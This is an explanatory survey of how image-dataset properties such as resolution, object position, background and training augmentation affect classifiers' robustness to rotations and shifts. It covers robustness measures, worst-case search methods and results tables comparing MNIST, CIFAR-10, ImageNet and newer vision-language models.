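# How the properties of image datasets affect classifiers' vulnerability to rotations, translations and other spatial transformations

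## What are spatial transformations, and how is vulnerability to them measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Engineers build one by adjusting the settings of a neural network until its labels match the ones people gave to a large collection of pictures, the training set. They then measure its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, on a separate test set. Most research on this subject uses MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object, 32 by 32 pixels) or ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories, which classifiers often take in at 224 by 224 pixels).

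A spatial transformation, such as a shift (also called a translation), rotation, rescaling or change of viewpoint, moves the content of an image without recolouring it. People don't notice a one-pixel shift in a photograph, but it may well change a classifier's prediction. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) found that, for some ImageNet networks, a one-pixel change had up to a 30% chance of changing the prediction. Newer systems still have the problem. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, and described them as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Mild spatial distortions often reduced their accuracy more than changes of colour or lighting that look far worse.

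### Invariance and equivariance

A classifier f is invariant to a transformation T if applying T never changes its answer, so that f(T(x)) = f(x) for every image x. A representation F inside the network is equivariant to T if F(T(x)) = T(F(x)). For example, moving the image four pixels to the left moves the network's map of detected features four pixels to the left too. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) states both definitions for shifts.

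Equivariance can produce invariance. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so its feature maps should shift with the content (equivariance), and the sum over all positions in a map should stay the same wherever the object is (invariance). Fukushima designed the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's networks, with this in mind in the 1980s. In practice, the argument fails because most networks discard some positions between layers, which introduces aliasing (distortion from sampling too coarsely).

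More invariance is not always better, because orientation can carry information about the label. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, give the example of a 6, which becomes a 9 when turned upside down. Researchers therefore first choose a set of allowed transformations small enough to keep the correct label the same. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image size, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on their ImageNet images.

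### Turning and shifting a picture

Put the origin at the centre of the image. A rotation by an angle θ followed by a shift of (δu, δv) sends the point (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

A point 10 pixels to the right of the centre, rotated by θ = 30° and then shifted 3 pixels to the right, moves to (11.66, 5), which lies between pixels.

Software gets round this by working backwards, as Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, set out. For each pixel of the new image it computes the matching place (x, y) in the old one and reads off a value there. The crude method copies the nearest pixel. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, blends the surrounding pixels:

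V = Σₙ Σₘ Uₙₘ · max(0, 1 − |x − m|) · max(0, 1 − |y − n|)

Here Uₙₘ is the old value in row n and column m. Any pixel at least one step away horizontally or vertically gets a weight of zero, so at most four contribute. At x = 7.25 and y = 4.5, the two pixels in column 7 get a weight of 0.375 each and the two in column 8 get 0.125 each.

Blending can soften a picture. For example, a half-pixel shift turns a white line one pixel wide into a grey line two pixels wide. Most rotations soften a picture slightly, so some of the damage that researchers attribute to rotation may come from the softening. This suspicion is reasonable, since Saxena and colleagues found that resampling operations were among the most harmful distortions they tried. Shifts by whole pixels avoid the problem.

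Shifting an image leaves an empty strip at its edge, and the choice of what to put there is called the border fill. Engstrom and colleagues mostly used black. Other options are to reflect the image at its edge or to reuse the pixels pushed off the opposite side, as Zhang did for CIFAR-10. Where a larger photograph exists, one can instead move a cropping window across it, so that real scenery fills the gap. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, argue for the moving window because it imitates a slight turn of the camera, in which a little of the scene leaves on one side and a little enters on the other.

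### Four measures

Average-case accuracy is the share of correct answers when each test image gets a random transformation from the allowed set. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every transformation in the set. Consistency measures whether the prediction stays the same, regardless of the true label. Shifman and Weiss define it as the probability that f(I) = f(T(I, Δ)) for a random image I and a random shift Δ. Zhang compares two random shifts of the same image, and Azulay and Weiss report the probability that the prediction changes, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

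A toy example shows how much these numbers can differ. Suppose a classifier labels four images, first unchanged and then under three one-pixel shifts.

| True label | Untouched | Left | Right | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| dog | dog | dog | dog | fox |
| car | car | car | van | car |
| ship | plane | plane | plane | plane |

Accuracy on the untouched images is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Seven of the twelve shifted answers are correct, so average-case accuracy is 58%. The classifier is right on all three shifts only for the cat, so worst-case accuracy is 25%. Ten of the twelve shifted answers match the untouched answer, so consistency is 83%. Three of those ten are for the ship, which the classifier gives the same wrong label every time.

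Datasets differ in difficulty, so comparing them often requires retained accuracy, which is accuracy under transformation divided by accuracy on the untouched images. In the toy case, retained accuracy is 78% on average (58 over 75) and 33% in the worst case.

Real models show the same spread. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested a small ImageNet model called XCiT-Nano on 169 wrap-around shifts of up to six pixels. Its ordinary accuracy was 70.4%, its consistency 83.7% and its worst-case accuracy 50.9%. A variant built to be unaffected by whole-pixel wrap-around shifts reached 100% consistency, so its worst-case accuracy necessarily equalled its ordinary accuracy. Both were 68.4%, two points below the unmodified model's ordinary accuracy, a loss that consistency alone would not reveal.

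Average accuracy can hide how many answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted the images given to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B. They counted 694 answers that went from right to wrong and 618 that went from wrong to right, a net loss of only 76 correct answers. Average and worst-case results also differed. The answer changed in 6.2% of trials, but 16.8% of the images had at least one shift that changed it.

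The fourth measure does not require a set of allowed transformations. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) look for the smallest transformation that changes the classifier's answer on each image, and average its size over many images. A higher score means a more invariant classifier. Rotations and translations are hard to compare in size because degrees and pixels have no common unit. Measuring how much the pixel values differ does not solve this, because once an object has moved clear of its old position, a slight shift and a large turn can produce exactly the same difference. Fawzi and Frossard instead treat each transformation as a gradual change and add up the small pixel changes along the way. The transformation's size is the total for the shortest such path, divided by the overall magnitude of the image. Their search starts at the original image and spreads outwards over a grid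 of transformations, nearest first, until the label changes.

That search becomes much slower as the number of parameters grows. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) offers a faster method, ManiFool. It uses the classifier's gradient to step towards the point where the label changes, while staying among transformed copies of the image. On MNIST, with shifts, rotation and scaling combined, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image, against 29.5 for Manitest, and found transformations of nearly the same size (1.26 against 1.25). For shifts alone the difference in size was larger, at 1.68 for ManiFool and 1.54 for Manitest.

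Path length is a good measure for comparing classifiers on the same images. It is less clearly suited to comparing datasets, because each degree of rotation changes the pixels of a finely textured photograph more than those of a smooth one.

### Searching for the worst case

Measured worst-case accuracy depends on how thoroughly the search covers the possible transformations. A grid search is the thorough option. Engstrom and colleagues tried every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which gives 775 versions of each image. The angles are 2° apart, but on ImageNet the shifts are 12 pixels apart, so the search can miss a one-pixel shift that causes an error, and the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the reported one.

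The worst-of-k method takes less computation. It draws k random transformations and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. In the toy case, one random shift gives an expected accuracy of 58%, two different shifts give 42%, and all three give the full worst case of 25%.

The third option, gradient search, is the standard way to attack a classifier by making tiny changes to an image's individual pixel values. The attacker computes the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, finds the small change that would raise it fastest, makes that change and repeats. Gradient search works poorly on angles and shifts. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier still had 63% accuracy after 200 gradient steps, compared with 20% after ten random tries and 3% after the grid. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial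 robustness* (2019), by a different group, confirmed that the grid finds the most failures.

Engstrom and colleagues explained the failure by plotting the loss against angle and shift for individual images. The surface has many low peaks, and a search that only moves uphill stops at the nearest one. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but wide flat stretches, where the gradient gives no direction. Pixel-by-pixel attacks have thousands of values to adjust, and their peaks tend to reach similar heights, so stopping at the nearest one matters little. With only three parameters, the nearest peak can be much lower than the highest. This also casts some doubt on ManiFool, which relies on gradients. Its close agreement with Manitest was found on MNIST and may not hold for photographs, whose loss surfaces are rougher.

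One solution is a global search that uses no gradients. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, divide the range of allowed angles, shifts and scales into boxes, test the centre of each, and keep splitting the boxes that could still contain a more damaging transformation. For an ImageNet classifier under rotation alone, this search, a grid search and random sampling all reduced accuracy to 58%. With shifts and scaling added, random sampling reduced accuracy to 49%, while the other two reduced it to 46%. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) uses the same tool for the same reason.

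An attacker can often fool a network with a handful of random transformations, because the harmful ones are not rare. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network's internals, only the ability to submit images and see its answers. Engstrom and colleagues found that a significant fraction of images are misclassified under at least a fifth of the transformations in the grid. For an image misclassified under exactly a fifth, ten random tries include at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Failures can also occur without an attacker, since a camera filming an object from a moving car captures it under many transformations each second.

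### Two routes from dataset to result

A dataset can affect these scores through its test images or through its training images, which shape what the model learns. Data augmentation, for example, trains the model on randomly transformed copies of the training images. Azulay and Weiss distinguish a fully invariant system, which gives the same answer for any pattern and its shifted copy, from a partially invariant one, which does so only for patterns that resemble its training images. They argue that augmentation produces only partial invariance, so the patterns a model is invariant for depend on the training set.

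For a fixed classifier, the difficulty of the test depends on the test images. A three-pixel shift leaves an object with a wide margin intact but can cut off part of one that touches the edge of the image. Backgrounds also affect difficulty. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), pairing test objects with hard backgrounds instead of random ones lowered fixed classifiers' accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points.

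Most benchmarks draw their training and test images from the same source, so the effects of the two usually occur together. MNIST and ImageNet also differ in image size, colour and number of categories, and any of these could be a confound, a difference other than the one under study that could also explain a result. Cleaner experiments vary only the training images or only the test images. They train classifiers on several versions of a dataset and test them on one version, or they test a single trained classifier on different images. To vary the test images, researchers often make composites by pasting a cut-out object onto a chosen background at a chosen place, size or angle.

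The properties under suspicion are these:

- Resolution: how many pixels the image has, and how finely they sample its detail.
- Object position: centre bias, the tendency of objects to lie near the middle, which *Corner Cases* (2025) attributes to the way people aim cameras.
- Object size and composition: photographer's bias, the habits such as centred close-ups that make a dataset's pictures alike.
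- Orientation: orientation bias, the tendency to appear at some angles far more than others, strong for coffee mugs and absent for baseballs.
- Background: what surrounds the object, and how hard it makes the object to recognise.
- Image border: what fills the space that a shift or rotation opens up.
- Training data: how many images there are, and how much they vary.

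## How differently do classifiers behave on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet?

MNIST contains 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Each digit sits in the middle of a plain black square, with a margin of about four pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs, 6,000 for each of ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs. Its classes are much narrower than CIFAR-10's, and more than a hundred are breeds of dog.

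The datasets also differ in difficulty. Even small networks label more than 99% of MNIST digits correctly. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists accuracies on the other two datasets for CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions and did not train on either dataset's labels. The largest of three CLIP versions scores 98.0% on CIFAR-10 and 83.9% on ImageNet.

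### One attack on three datasets

The best-known comparison of the three datasets comes from Engstrom and colleagues, who posted it in 2017 and published it in 2019. It tested networks of that time, and its numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

They used a small convolutional network adapted from a software tutorial for MNIST, a ResNet (a deep convolutional network with shortcut links between its layers) for CIFAR-10, and a larger ResNet called ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They tested each network on rotations (up to 30°) and shifts (about 10% of the image width), first separately and then together, searching the 775-point grid for the worst-case combination.

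The table gives accuracy after standard training, with retained accuracy in parentheses. For example, the ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy of 31.42%, divided by its ordinary accuracy of 75.96%, gives a retained accuracy of 41%.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched images | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| Random shift and rotation | 94.23% (95%) | 60.93% (66%) | 63.39% (83%) |
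| Worst shift | 89.80% (90%) | 66.17% (71%) | 60.42% (80%) |
| Worst rotation | 70.98% (71%) | 24.71% (27%) | 44.98% (59%) |
| Worst shift and rotation together | 26.02% (26%) | 2.80% (3%) | 31.42% (41%) |

CIFAR-10 classifiers retain the least accuracy in every test. MNIST classifiers retain the most under shifts alone and under rotations alone, but ImageNet classifiers retain the most when an attacker can combine the two.

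On MNIST, combining shifts and rotations causes more errors than the two cause separately, even when those errors are added together. Shifts alone cause errors on 10.2% of the test digits and rotations alone on 29.0%, so at most 39.2% are misclassified under one or the other. The full grid of combinations causes errors on 74.0%. At least 34.8% of the digits are therefore classified correctly under every shift and every rotation tested separately, but misclassified under some combination of the two. On ImageNet the corresponding share is at most 13.6%, assuming the rotation-only search used the same angles as the full grid.

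The ranking also depends on how many transformations the attacker tries. With ten random tries per image, accuracy was 73% on MNIST, 48% on ImageNet and 20% on CIFAR-10. MNIST still retained the largest share of its original accuracy (74%, against 63% for ImageNet), and it loses that lead only when the search covers all 775 combinations. Few combinations are harmful for any one digit, so random transformations reduce accuracy very little, but most digits have at least one harmful combination.

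### Changes in training

Engstrom and colleagues also trained several more networks on each dataset. The next table gives their worst-case accuracy under shifts and rotations together.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| Standard without random crops | same as standard | 1.86% | 16.52% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% |
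| The same over a wider range | 96.95% | 61.69% | 33.86% |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% |
| Worst-of-10 over a wider range | 97.88% | 71.15% | 50.23% |
| Pixel-level attacks | 1.20% | 6.02% | not reported |

A random crop cuts a randomly placed window out of a training image, so the object appears in a slightly different place each time. Standard training includes random crops for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not for MNIST. Without random crops, worst-case accuracy under shifts alone fell from 66% to 46% on CIFAR-10 and from 60% to 45% on ImageNet. Accuracy under rotations alone also fell, from 45% to 34% on ImageNet, even though cropping doesn't rotate the image.

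Removing the crops also changes the ranking. Under the combined attack, the ImageNet network without crops retains 23% of its ordinary accuracy, slightly less than MNIST's 26%. MNIST then comes first in all three worst-case tests, although this 3-point margin is too small to show that it is really ahead under the combined attack. ImageNet's original lead under that attack therefore seems to come at least partly from the usual way of training ImageNet networks.

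Data augmentation with random rotations and shifts almost solved the problem on MNIST and raised worst-case accuracy by 56 points on CIFAR-10, but it added only 1.5 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet result is somewhat suspect, because augmentation lowered the network's worst-case accuracy under shifts alone from 60% to 46%, which would be an odd effect of training on shifted images. It also lowered accuracy on untouched images from 76% to 66%. The random shifts may have replaced the usual crops instead of adding to them, since the network trained without crops had almost the same shift-only accuracy (45%). Engstrom and colleagues do not say whether the shifts replaced the crops. If so, the fair baseline is the network trained without crops, which scored 16.52%, and augmentation roughly doubled that.

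Worst-of-10 training, a harder form of augmentation, uses only the most damaging of ten random transformations of each training image and takes about six times as long as standard training. Compared with ordinary augmentation, it raised accuracy on transformed images by 1.5 points on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. The ImageNet network also kept its full accuracy on untouched images (76.14%), so the two ImageNet runs may have differed in more than the choice of transformations. Widening the range to rotations of 40° and translations of 13% of the image width helped slightly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on ImageNet.

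Another remedy is to have the unchanged network classify several randomly transformed copies of the test image and then take the most common label. With standard networks, voting raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet from 31% to 40% but lowered it on MNIST from 26% to 19%. Combining voting with worst-of-10 training gave the best results on all three datasets: 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

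CIFAR-10 ranks last under standard training but not after worst-of-10 training, when its network retains 76% of its ordinary accuracy under the combined attack, compared with 69% for ImageNet and 98% for MNIST. CIFAR-10's rank therefore depends on how the network is trained, not only on its images.

### Pixel-level and spatial robustness

In a pixel-by-pixel attack, the attacker may change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. The usual defence is to train the network on images altered in this way. One might hope that this training would also help the network cope better with shifts and rotations.

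On MNIST it did much worse. Worst-case accuracy fell from 26% to 1% under the combined attack and from 90% to 34% under shifts alone, but hardly changed under rotations alone (71% before, 72% after). On CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy rose slightly under the combined attack, from 2.80% to 6.02%, but fell by 7 points under shifts alone and by 4 points under rotations alone. Most of that fall reflects a general loss of accuracy, since the network's accuracy on untouched images had dropped from 93% to 80%. Its retained accuracy barely changed, going from 71% to 74% for shifts and from 27% to 26% for rotations.

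Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent. When they combined the two kinds of attack, the total drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate drops.

Others have argued that the two kinds of robustness conflict. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for a toy task in which each image has one pixel that strongly indicates the label and many that indicate it weakly. A classifier that relies on the strong pixel withstands small changes in pixel values, because they barely affect that pixel. But a shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction can move the strong pixel to any of 49 places and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier can avoid this by ignoring those 49 places and adding up the weak pixels elsewhere, but then a small coordinated change to all of them reverses the total. MNIST may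 resemble this toy task more than photographs do, because its digits are centred and so the informative pixels are in much the same places. That would explain why pixel-level training did so much damage on MNIST, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *You can't have it all*, looked for the conflict in practice, using random rather than worst-case transformations on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Training against larger pixel changes steadily lowered spatial robustness, and training on larger rotations steadily lowered pixel-level robustness. The CIFAR-10 results above are consistent with this in the average case, where pixel-level training lowered accuracy under random shifts and rotations from 61% to 58%. Only the worst-case score for the combined attack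 rose.

Kamath and colleagues also offer a proof, but it is less convincing than their experiments. It assumes a classifier that withstands pixel changes large enough to turn the typical pattern of one class into that of the other. In the limiting case they emphasise, the classifier's error rate under such changes approaches zero. But no classifier could get that rate much below one half, because the altered images of one class look almost exactly like unaltered images of the other.

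### What else differs between the three set-ups?

The three experiments differ in many ways besides the name of the dataset.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image width | 28 pixels | 32 pixels | 299 pixels |
| Colour | grey | colour | colour |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | about 1.28 million |
| Background | plain black | real scenery | real scenery |
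| Network | small convolutional network | small ResNet | ResNet-50 |
| Random crops in standard training | no | yes | yes |
| Largest shift | 3 pixels (10.7% of width) | 3 pixels (9.4%) | 24 pixels (8.0%) |
| Step between shifts in the grid | 1.5 pixels | 1.5 pixels | 12 pixels |

The last two rows describe the attack. Engstrom and colleagues give a width of 299 pixels for ImageNet, which makes its shifts the smallest relative to image width. The standard protocol that Shifman and Weiss describe resizes each image to 256 by 256 pixels and then crops it to 224 by 224. A 24-pixel shift would be 10.7% of that final width, the same as on MNIST.

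The step size matters because a shift of 1.5 pixels requires blending neighboring pixels, which blurs the image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, 16 of the 25 shifts in the grid involve a half-pixel in at least one direction. On ImageNet, every shift is a whole number of pixels. Some of the damage attributed to shifts on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from blurring.

Under standard training, CIFAR-10 classifiers may do worse than ImageNet classifiers because their images are about a ninth as wide, their training set is about 25 times smaller, and their network is smaller. Low resolution can't be the only cause, because MNIST images are smaller still and MNIST classifiers do better than both under single transformations. MNIST's advantage could come from its simple shapes or from its plain background, since black fill blends into the background of a digit but leaves a visible edge in a photograph. Loss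 of content at the edge is a less likely explanation, because Engstrom and colleagues still found large drops in accuracy on padded images, where nothing falls outside the frame. The difference in the number of classes should have made ImageNet classifiers more vulnerable than CIFAR-10 classifiers, because a small change to an image should more easily change the predicted label when there are 1,000 classes, many of them similar.

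*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* provides a cleaner comparison. It applies the same 775-point grid and the same network design, ResNet-32, to CIFAR-10 and to SVHN, a set of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. Both datasets have ten classes and colour images 32 pixels wide. The scores are averages over five training runs.

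| Training | SVHN: untouched | SVHN: worst case | CIFAR-10: untouched | CIFAR-10: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.48% | 18.85% | 92.11% | 9.52% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 93.97% | 82.60% | 89.93% | 58.29% |
| Worst-of-10 | 96.03% | 90.35% | 91.76% | 71.17% |

SVHN retains more in every row (20% against 10% after standard training, and 88% against 65% after augmentation). Resolution, colour, number of classes and network design are the same for both datasets, so they can't explain the gap. Possible explanations include the simpler shapes of digits, SVHN's larger training set and the natural tilt of its house numbers, which exposes the network to some rotation even under standard training.

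The CIFAR-10 column also shows roughly how much these scores vary for reasons unrelated to the dataset. With standard training, this network scored 9.52% in the worst case, while the ResNet that Engstrom and colleagues used scored 2.80% under nearly the same attack. That 6.7-point difference is twice the rise that pixel-level training produced on CIFAR-10, so it would be unwise to read much into that rise.

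### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison, with all three datasets and a worst-case search, on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026), which covers CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but only random rotations. Its main tests use angles of up to 30°, and it tests other ranges, up to 60°, only on ImageNet. Its models include ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The transformers are ViT-B/16, trained on labelled photographs, and DINOv2, trained on 142 million unlabelled images. The table gives accuracy before and after rotation by up to 30°, with retained accuracy in parentheses.

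| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.32% to 91.15% (95%) | 77.91% to 75.12% (96%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.79% to 96.62% (99%) | 81.67% to 77.29% (95%) |
| DINOv2 | 98.81% to 97.27% (98%) | 84.27% to 82.82% (98%) |

In the older experiment, classifiers kept 81% of their ordinary accuracy under random rotations on CIFAR-10 and 89% on ImageNet. Here the gap has almost disappeared, and for ViT-B/16 it has reversed. However, the CIFAR-10 networks had the advantage of extra training. They were first trained on ImageNet or another large collection, then on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 pixels and randomly rotated. The ImageNet scores come from public models with no further training. The result shows that this kind of training can remove CIFAR-10's disadvantage at these angles, but not that its images are as easy to classify under rotation as ImageNet's.

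The same experiment included CIFAR-100, which has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10 but only 600 per class. Every network retained less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. ResNet-50 fell from 95% to 89%, DINOv2 from 98% to 94% and ViT-B/16 from 99% to 97%. This suggests that finer classes make answers easier to change, although having fewer examples per class could have the same effect.

CIFAR-10's disadvantage returns when the test includes larger rotations than the training did. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) took a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 with only small rotations. Averaged over eight rotations spaced 45° apart, they retained 60% and 65% of their ordinary accuracy, respectively. The corresponding figures for STL-10, which has similar classes but images 96 pixels wide, were 75%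 and 78%. STL-10's images came from ImageNet, so the models' earlier training may explain some of the difference.

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used the same eight angles on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 49.0% for ResNet-50 and from 79.4% to 58.8% for a vision transformer, so the two networks retained 67% and 74% of their accuracy. By this measure, ImageNet falls between CIFAR-10 and STL-10 for both types of network, although comparisons across papers are rough. CLIP retained more of its accuracy (87%), falling from 77.1% to 67.0%.

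Recent worst-case results for shifts on ImageNet have no matching test on the smaller datasets. Michaeli and Soudry moved a cropping window across each photograph to imitate a moving camera, and in a second test they shifted the image by fractions of a pixel. In both tests, their shift-resistant network had higher worst-case accuracy than the ordinary vision transformers they compared it with, although they had not designed it for either kind of shift.

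Vision-language models still make similar errors. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often changed their answers after shifts of a few pixels. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues come closer to comparing datasets in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026). They tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, by showing them pairs of images and asking whether rotating the first could produce the second. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

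| Images | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.50% | 92.67% |
| Sketches of objects | 92.25% | 86.50% |
| Characters from 50 scripts | 75.55% | 76.90% |
| Handwritten English letters | 67.84% | 68.27% |

Nearly all the errors on English letters were failures to recognise a true match. GPT-5.2 accepted only 39% of the matching rotated pairs but rejected 97% of the pairs that didn't match. Matching pairs is a different task from classification, and the angles also differed (10° to 90° for characters, and quarter or half turns for photographs and sketches). Still, handwriting was the hardest material for these models, whereas handwritten digits were the easiest for small networks trained on rotated and shifted copies of them. Qiu and colleagues attribute the weakness to training mainly on natural photographs, which offer far more clues to an object's identity than a few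 pen strokes.

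## Does higher image resolution make a classifier more stable?

CIFAR-10 classifiers retained the least accuracy in the older three-dataset comparison, and low resolution is a plausible cause because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. Nobody seems to have tested this properly by training one network on the same photographs at several resolutions, then rotating the test images and shifting them by the same fraction of their width. Indirect evidence suggests that extra pixels protect fine detail when software rotates or shifts an image. They do not remove the main structural cause of instability under small shifts, which is that most networks discard positions between layers.

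### Three meanings of resolution

"Resolution" can mean the number of pixels in the stored image, in the network's input, or across the object. Suppose a photograph 500 pixels wide shows a dog 100 pixels wide. Shrinking the photograph to 224 pixels wide for an ImageNet network leaves the dog about 45 pixels wide. Cropping to the dog and enlarging the crop makes the dog 224 pixels wide, but adds no detail beyond the original 100 pixels.

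Experiments often change only one of these. In the recent rotation tests, for example, the CIFAR-10 networks received images enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels wide, which added no detail. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) describes the same limitation with ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged ImageNet photographs stored at 224 pixels. Testing at a higher resolution than in training rarely helped on ImageNet-C, because enlarging the stored images added no detail.

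A given rotation moves each point by the same fraction of the image width at any resolution. The distance is the angle in radians times the point's distance from the centre. For a point at the middle of the right-hand edge, a 10° rotation (0.1745 radians) gives 0.1745 × 16 = 2.8 pixels in a 32-pixel image and 0.1745 × 112 = 19.5 pixels in a 224-pixel image, both 8.7% of the width. A one-pixel shift, however, is 3.1% of the width of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image but only 0.45% of the width of a 224-pixel image, so a fair comparison between resolutions has to fix the shift as a fraction of the width.

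### Interpolation loss

Rotating an image or shifting it by a fraction of a pixel blends neighbouring pixels, which destroys the finest detail first. For example, a row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 contains the finest stripes that a pixel grid can hold. After a half-pixel shift, each new pixel is the average of one black and one white neighbour, so the row becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. The stripes are now uniform grey, and no later processing can recover them.

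At twice the resolution, the same stripes become 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. A half-pixel shift gives 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, so the edges are softer but the stripes are still there. In general, a half-pixel shift multiplies the contrast of a smooth stripe pattern that repeats every p pixels by cos(π/p), which is 0 for p = 2 and 0.71 for p = 4. Stripes that repeat every 2 pixels in a 32-pixel image would repeat every 14 pixels in a 224-pixel image of the same scene and would keep 97% of their contrast.

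Rotation removes the finest detail from a 224-pixel photograph as easily as from a 32-pixel image, but a classifier can probably do without a dog's individual hairs, whereas the finest detail in a 32-pixel image may be the dog's eyes. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image before enlarging it loses detail at the 32-pixel scale, while rotating it after enlarging it loses very little additional detail.

At ImageNet's usual input size, interpolation seems to account for little of the instability. Michaeli and Soudry found that the consistency of XCiT-Nano, a small ImageNet model, was 83.7% for whole-pixel shifts, which need no interpolation. It was only slightly lower, at 82.0%, for half-pixel shifts, which blur the image as much as any shift can.

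### Strides and aliasing

That cause is mostly the stride, the spacing between the positions that a layer keeps. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every second position in each direction, which saves much computation. Zhang gives an example using max-pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its largest value. Max-pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one pixel first gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which doubles the total response although the pattern is the same.

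The operation can be split into two steps, and the second causes the problem. The first step takes the maximum at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and this row shifts when the input shifts. The second step keeps every other entry. One set of alternate entries contains both zeros and the other contains neither, so a one-pixel shift in the input changes which set the layer keeps.

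The sampling theorem gives the condition for avoiding this. Samples determine a signal completely only if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. A layer with stride 2 can therefore sample patterns without this error if they repeat every four positions or more slowly. Finer patterns appear in the samples as coarser ones, which is called aliasing. In films, aliasing can make a wheel seem to spin backwards because the camera takes too few frames per second. The row 0, 1, 1, 1 does repeat every four positions, but its sharp dips contain finer components that cause the error.

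Strides multiply through the network. In InceptionResNetV2, an ImageNet network that Azulay and Weiss tested, the combined factor is 60. The final feature map is guaranteed to move in step with the image only if the shift is a multiple of 60 pixels in both directions, or one shift in 3,600. ResNet-50 reduces a 224-pixel image to a map 7 positions wide, a factor of 32, so the guarantee holds for one shift in 1,024. A larger image gives the same network a larger final map but doesn't change these proportions, because they depend only on the strides.

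The instability grows with depth. Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the intermediate layers of three ImageNet networks and moved the input by one pixel. The prediction changed less than 5% of the time for the early layers and more often for deeper ones. The spacing is also visible in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026). They trained simple MNIST networks with pooling windows of 2, 3 and 4 pixels, and accuracy under shifts peaked every 2, 3 and 4 pixels respectively.

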